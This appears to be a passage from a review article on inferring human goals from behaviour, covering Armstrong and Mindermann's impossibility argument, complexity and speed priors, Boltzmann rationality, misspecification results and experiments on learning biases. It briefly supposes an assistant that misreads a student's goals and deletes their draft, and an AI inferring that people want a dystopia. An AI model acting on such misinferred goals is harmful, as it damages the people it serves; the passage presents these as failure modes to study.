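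Armstrong fell back on the argument about negation, which doesn't rely on Conjecture 9. Kokotajlo thought that this argument, too, would make Occam's razor useless everywhere, since any theory has a twin with two changes that cancel out. Armstrong answered that Occam's razor plainly works elsewhere, so human goals must be a different kind of problem. A planner that minimises costs takes no more code than one that maximises rewards, so either version might be shorter, depending on the details of the programming language. A strict search would always reject the twin only if the twin were always the original plus two minus signs, and therefore slightly longer. Which version is chosen would not affect any prediction in physics, but the sign of a reward function determines whether an assistant helps or harms.

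Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as possible, and that simplicity does not reliably distinguish a goal from its opposite. Kokotajlo showed that the believable pair could still be simpler than the degenerate ones, but the exchange did not settle whether it is.

### Counting information and running time

Armstrong later restated the argument in terms of information. A person's biases and preferences together contain more information than the person's policy, so nobody can deduce them from the policy without adding something. A commenter objected that behaviour contains a lot of information, most of which we normally treat as irrelevant to what people believe and want. The reply was that "humans are always fully rational" explains all of this behaviour and is strictly simpler than any explanation that includes biases. This reply assumes Conjecture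 9. A reward function that makes every action rational has to encode every action, so it is about as complex as the policy. The dispute is over whether the believable pair is more complex than that. If Kokotajlo's hypothesis were true, a short instruction to take the simplest pair would supply the missing information.

Kokotajlo suggested that a speed prior, which penalises slow programs as well as long ones, would suit a finite mind better than pure simplicity. He imagined a universe with simple laws whose inhabitants simulate our universe and write out his policy in flaming letters. A program that runs that universe until it finds the letters might be a very short way to specify his behaviour, but it would be impractically slow.

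Armstrong and Mindermann show in an appendix that penalising slowness does not remove the degenerate pairs. The indifferent planner never uses its reward function, so it takes about as long to run as the policy. The greedy planner is slower if it checks every available action, because the reward function runs the whole policy for each one. With a thousand actions, it runs the policy a thousand times. This adds only about ten bits under a measure that adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. A measure that adds the running time itself imposes a much larger penalty, but the greedy planner can avoid it if planners can read the reward function's code. It can then detect that the reward function only checks actions against a policy, and run that policy once. As before, this doesn't show that the believable pair is slower or longer.

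Armstrong and Mindermann consider other repairs. Limiting only the reward function's complexity would still allow the indifferent pair, whose reward function is zero. Limiting only the planner's complexity would allow the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but an observer could get around this by using the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest. Armstrong also doubts that excluding bad reward functions one by one would help much. He thinks so many are simpler than the right one that excluding them all would in effect mean writing the right one by hand.

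Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who republished Armstrong's post in a series on learning human values, cautioned people in machine learning that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly carry over to every form of regularisation, though he considers it suggestive. One reason is that the proof requires simple conversions between policies, planners and reward functions. A neural network whose structure makes it act on its reward function may have no simple way to represent an indifferent planner. In that case, however, the designer's choice of structure, not the penalty on complexity, excludes the planner.

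### Goals that are short to state and hard to achieve

A different way of using complexity appears in Vanessa Kosoy's *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023*, an overview of a research programme that seeks a mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Kosoy doesn't look for the simplest pair. She looks for a goal that is much simpler than any policy that achieves it equally well. Let K stand for Kolmogorov complexity and U for a candidate goal. If the observer knows the agent's prior beliefs about the world, the score of U as an explanation of a policy π is

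min K(π′) − K(U),

where the minimum is over all policies π′ that do at least as well as π according to U. The highest score that any goal achieves measures how much like an agent π is, and the goals at or near that score are the candidates for what it wants.

Suppose π has a complexity of 50,000 bits. A goal that takes 1,000 bits to state, and that no simpler policy achieves as well, scores 49,000. The contrived goal of doing exactly what π does takes about 50,000 bits to state, so it scores about zero or less. Negated goals also score badly. If π is good at achieving U, it is terrible at achieving the opposite, and some very simple policy will probably do at least as well. Kosoy's method can therefore separate a goal from its negation, which simplicity alone could not reliably do. It can do this because it considers only how well the behaviour serves each goal, which excludes any planner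 that systematically pursues the opposite of its goal.

A reader of *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023* pointed out that explicit optimisation can be very simple, which is a problem for this measure. In chess, for example, a short program can play perfectly by searching every possible game, given enough time, so perfect play would get a low score. Kosoy agreed, and expects a realistic version of the measure to count computation as well as program length.

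Kosoy also has not shown that a high score identifies a single goal. She conjectured that if a policy is optimal for two goals, the goals must agree locally, up to rescaling and adding a constant. Another reader suggested changing a goal somewhere that the optimal policy never goes. Kosoy accepted that this makes the conjecture false as stated, because setting the value to zero after an action the agent never takes can leave its best policy unchanged. Other versions of the conjecture might still be true.

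Even a corrected conjecture would be of limited use for people. Kosoy expects that an observer could infer a goal more or less perfectly only as the score grows without limit, when the agent is already optimal. At any finite score, errors in the inferred goal might cancel whatever an assistant gained by pursuing it more effectively. She suggests giving the assistant an additional advantage, such as hardware that computes faster than the person can.

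## Which assumptions let goals be inferred, and how they fail

An observer can't identify a person's goals from behaviour alone, even by favouring the simplest explanation, and so must assume something about how people turn goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they determine what counts as a goal and what as a mistake.

### Obvious assumptions

The reader who gave the sandwich example thought that a reasonable number of ordinary cases like it should leave few harmful reward functions, because each case would rule out a large share of them. Armstrong did not agree that the remaining candidates would be safe. He asked to see the constraints written out, because he suspected that they would look trickier the more explicit they became.

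The reader then sketched a scoring rule that used a large set of examples of what people do and don't do. A planner and reward function would score well if together they predicted these examples, and if the reward function also predicted them by itself. The greedy pair, which rewards whatever the person does, scores perfectly on both tests, and the sandwich doesn't rule it out either.

Another reader suggested looking for a simple goal that people are good at achieving, but noticed that this tends to pick out things people want only as a means to something else. Someone else asked what would happen if human actions, for reasons nobody yet understands, made a dystopia more likely than random actions would. An AI that assumed people are better than random at getting what they want might infer that they want the dystopia.

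Some mistakes seem detectable without knowing the goal. Suppose a person swaps an A token and an E token for a B, the B for a C, and the C for an A. They end up with the A they started with, minus an E. If they later give up an A for ten Es, they evidently value Es, so it looks as if they overlook small losses. The reader who gave this example pointed out that this conclusion holds only if the person doesn't value trading itself, since someone who enjoys trading gave up one E for three enjoyable trades.

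### Assuming a fixed kind of rationality

Most IRL methods use one model of how goals produce behaviour. In the optimality model, people always take the best action. In Boltzmann rationality, they take better actions more often, and the probability of taking action a in state s is proportional to

exp(β Q(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect if they take that action and act optimally afterwards. The number β represents how reliably they choose well. At zero they choose at random, and as β grows they approach optimality. If studying is worth 1 to the student and watching TV is worth 0, the student studies 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% of the time when β is 3.

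An observer can reverse this calculation. If the student studies on 73 evenings out of 100, studying must be worth about 1/β more than TV. Assuming Boltzmann rationality excludes the negated pair, because a Boltzmann-rational person is never more likely to choose the worse option. But it also makes the observer interpret every systematic mistake as a preference. If the student watches TV on nine exam nights out of ten, the observer has to conclude that TV is worth about 2.2/β more than studying on those nights.

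*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An observer who assumes the student makes only random errors cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Assuming a specific bias helps only if the student has that bias. An observer who thought the student overvalued short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and an assistant acting on this might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

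In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) work out how far behaviour can depart from the standard models before an observer with unlimited data infers the wrong goal. Under their weaker standard, an inferred reward function is correct if it has the same optimal policies as the true one. Under their stronger standard, it must also rank all policies in the same order.

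The optimality model fails both standards if it is wrong in any way. The Boltzmann model meets the weaker standard if people have some chance of taking every action and take the best actions most often, even if their probabilities don't follow the exponential formula. It meets the stronger standard only if people are Boltzmann-rational and the observer is wrong only about the value of β. A third common model, in which people maximise reward plus a bonus for varying their choices, gets the ranking right only if the mistake is in the size of the bonus.

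For example, suppose that studying is worth 1 to the student, exercise 0.5 and TV 0. The student studies 60% of the time, watches TV 30% of the time and exercises 10% of the time. An observer using the Boltzmann model correctly infers that studying is best, but wrongly infers that TV is better than exercise. An assistant relying on this inference would give bad advice whenever studying was impossible. The student who usually watches TV before exams fails even the weaker standard.

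The observer also needs to know the person's discount factor, which is how much they value a reward one step away compared with the same reward now. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that an arbitrarily small error in this factor can lead to a large error in the inferred reward function. If a commuter's factor is 0.90, adding 1,000 to the reward for boarding a train and subtracting 1,111 one step later changes none of their decisions, because 0.90 × 1,111 is about 1,000. At 0.91, the same change makes boarding about 11 worse, which could outweigh the ordinary reasons to take the train. The reward functions with and without these amounts therefore fit the commuter's behaviour equally well, but can lead to opposite decisions at 0.91. With larger amounts, an even smaller error in the factor would cause the same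 conflict. A slight mistake about how actions change the world can cause an equally large error.

These are worst-case results that allow for goals hardly anyone has, such as a bonus of 1,000 for boarding a train. Skalse and Abate note that their negative results might not hold if the observer can restrict the set of possible reward functions.

Skalse and Abate also prove that a small error in the observed policy can produce a large error in the inferred goal. Someone who chooses tea over coffee on 50.1% of mornings and someone who does so on 49.9% have opposite preferences under the Boltzmann model, but it would take a great many mornings to tell them apart. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof only shows a problem for people who are almost indifferent between everything, and they expect such people to be rare. If the observer has the right β, the error matters little to these people.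 But if the observer has overestimated β, nearly even choices could come from someone who cares a great deal and chooses badly.

### Learning the biases

An observer who doesn't trust any fixed model could try to learn the planner from data. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tested this on simulated demonstrators whose true rewards they knew. The demonstrators moved around random 14×14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties, and any step could accidentally take them sideways.

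One demonstrator was optimal and five had biases. The naive one set out for a large reward but gave in to a smaller one on the way. The sophisticated one foresaw this temptation and took a longer, more dangerous route to avoid it. The myopic one planned only a few steps ahead, and the overconfident and underconfident ones misjudged the risk of slipping. Each also had a Boltzmann-noisy version, for a total of twelve demonstrators.

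Shah and colleagues used a neural network as the planner, which turned a grid and its rewards into a policy. They could adjust either the network or the rewards until the policy matched a demonstrator's behaviour. In one method, they revealed the rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 demonstrations, trained the network on those, and then inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. In another, they revealed none of the rewards. They first trained the network to copy a simulated optimal agent, and then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator.

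The table gives their results under their own column names. The reward figures show how much of the maximum reward an optimal planner obtains by pursuing the inferred rewards. The last column shows how often each method predicted the optimal demonstrator's actions on new grids with the same rewards but different walls.

| Column name | Method | Reward, average of all demonstrators | Reward, optimal demonstrator | Actions predicted, optimal demonstrator |
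|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Network assumes optimality | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Boltzmann | Network assumes Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Algorithm 1 | Network learns from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Joint w/ init | Network starts near-optimal, then learns with the rewards | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Joint w/o init | Same, without the near-optimal start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
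| VI | Exact planning instead of a network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

(The text of the paper gives 86.2% for the method without known rewards when the demonstrator is optimal. That figure belongs to a variant that adjusts the network and the rewards in turn.)

On average, learning the biases worked better than assuming a fixed model. Assuming optimality did especially badly with noise, recovering only 8.5% of the reward from the demonstrator whose only flaw was Boltzmann noise. Knowing some rewards helped most with the noisy naive and sophisticated demonstrators, recovering over 98% of the reward, compared with about 75% for the Boltzmann assumption.

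How well a system predicts people is a poor test of whether it has found their goals. The method without a near-optimal start was the best at predicting the optimal demonstrator, but it was almost useless for finding out what any demonstrator wanted. The walls had moved, so it had not just memorised routes. Training fitted its planner and rewards to the behaviour together, but did not require high reward values to mark things the demonstrator liked. Starting from an optimal agent supplied that assumption. Exact planning recovered 98.1% of the reward but predicted only about a quarter of the actions.

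Shah and colleagues concluded that the neural planner's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning biases. They cited the results for the optimal demonstrator, where exact planning scored 98.1% and the neural planner about 87%. That comparison favours exact planning because its model of the demonstrator was correct in this case. Across all twelve demonstrators, exact planning averaged 71.9%, below both of the successful learning methods. Shah and colleagues recommended combining data with what is already known about human biases. They also called it a strong assumption that someone plans in the same way across tasks, since people may have different biases in different areas of life.

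### Learning from labelled goals

Supervised reward inference, a method from 2025, does not use a planner. It trains a neural network on examples of behaviour labelled with the rewards behind it, and the network learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour. On the same grid benchmark, with 5,000 labelled tasks for training and 2,000 more for validation, it came close to the maximum score for all twelve kinds of demonstrator, and for each kind it equalled or beat the method that learns a planner from known rewards.

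The behaviour doesn't even have to be an attempt at the task. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm reached towards the place where an object should go without ever picking the object up. On a scale where 0 is the starting distance from the target and 1 is the target itself, a robot trained on the inferred rewards averaged 0.82, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitated the gesture got no closer than the starting distance. The network could also learn from arms that systematically reached for the wrong place, as long as that place revealed the right one. With labels, an observer can in principle learn from someone who always does the opposite of what they want.

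The labelled examples didn't always cover every situation a robot might explore. In situations they missed, the network sometimes assigned high rewards to the wrong outcomes, and the robot pursued them.

The method also requires the behaviour it is applied to to be of the same kind as the behaviour it was trained on. A network trained on students playing laboratory games might be badly wrong about the same students at exam time. In a simulation the programmer writes the rewards, but for people somebody has to decide what they wanted. Telling volunteers to win a game doesn't guarantee that winning is their goal, since one of them may prefer to let a friend win. Anyone who labels that volunteer's losing move a mistake is supplying the normative assumption themselves.

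### People who are still learning

All of these methods treat the person's way of choosing as fixed, but people often discover what they like by trying things. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a film service whose customer tries several genres before settling on thrillers. The customer's early choices are a poor guide to their preferences, but the observer has to infer those preferences while the customer is still experimenting.

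One way to model the customer is as a no-regret learner, whose average regret per choice shrinks towards zero over time. An observer can then find the best option by assuming it is whatever the customer chose last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss from this rule exceeds the customer's total regret by at most 1.

The rest of the customer's preferences may stay hidden. A customer who always chooses thrillers might like only thrillers or like all genres equally, and would have no regret in either case. Any guess at the reward function must be wrong by at least half the distance between these two possibilities in one of the cases, and observing more thriller choices doesn't reduce that minimum error. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conclude that observing a no-regret learner is guaranteed to reveal only the preferred action, which is little use if thrillers are unavailable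 and the service has to recommend something else.

An observer can learn more from a Boltzmann-rational learner. This customer's estimates of the rewards become accurate over time, but the customer still sometimes chooses worse options, with probabilities that depend on those estimates. If they eventually choose thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%, the observer can infer that thrillers are worth ln 2/β, or about 0.7/β, more than comedies, and that comedies are worth about 1.1/β more than documentaries. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, the average error in such inferences falls towards zero as the choices accumulate.

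Imperfect choices can be more informative than perfect ones, provided the observer knows how the imperfections arise. Abdel Sadek and colleagues admit that the Boltzmann model does not capture bounded rationality, because a person would have to estimate the value of every option perfectly to make mistakes in exactly the proportions it predicts. Both models also assume that the learning succeeds, so neither fits the student who watches TV before every exam and never changes.

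### Looking inside the person

An observer could also examine how a person makes decisions. Two people may behave identically for different reasons, and their brains might reveal the difference. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a poker player called Alice. Suppose she calls a large bet with a weak hand and loses. She may have wanted the money and overestimated her cards, or she may have known she would lose and wanted her opponent to win. An observer who could see her estimate of her chances could tell these explanations apart.

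That estimate is hard to recognise. Suppose a scan finds a signal in Alice's brain that rises just before she calls. It might represent her confidence in her cards, her excitement, or her wish to please her opponent. The observer could check whether the signal changes with the cards she holds, but her excitement probably does too. Calling one signal a belief and another a desire requires a rule about what makes a signal one or the other, and the brain doesn't label its signals. Armstrong's button-pressing agent had no hidden parts, and knowing its complete program still wasn't enough to tell which button it wanted to press.

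One reader of Armstrong's post doubted that there is always a right answer about an agent's goals. The reader argued that if nobody built the agent out of a planner and a reward function, no way of dividing it into the two is true, though some are more useful than others. The reader also pointed out that people, unlike the button-pressing agent, can consider a proposed description of their goals and approve or reject it. Their answers would give an observer new evidence, but answering is also behaviour, so the observer needs a further assumption about when to believe them. Alice, for example, may be embarrassed to say that she lost on purpose, or she may not know why she called.

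### Why people usually agree about each other's goals

People routinely infer each other's goals with reasonable success without a theory of planners. A commenter on Armstrong's post noted that markets, relationships and even walking down a street depend on this ability, and that scams exploit its failures. Someone replied that it works mainly because people spend their time with others like themselves, and that random strangers would mostly puzzle each other.

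This success doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which concerns an observer with no normative assumptions. Human observers assume, among many other things, that others dislike pain, that exhausted people choose badly, and that regret usually indicates a mistake. Two people who share these assumptions will tend to agree about why a third watched TV before an exam, but their agreement doesn't show that the behaviour alone was enough to reach that conclusion.

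People may share these assumptions because human minds are built alike, or because rationality is partly a social norm that people learn. Children have to give reasons for what they do, and they find out which reasons other people accept. Adults then try to act in ways that others will understand, which makes their goals easier to infer. Both explanations can be partly true, but if the norms are learned, we should expect more disagreement between societies than within them. The finding that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways fits that expectation.
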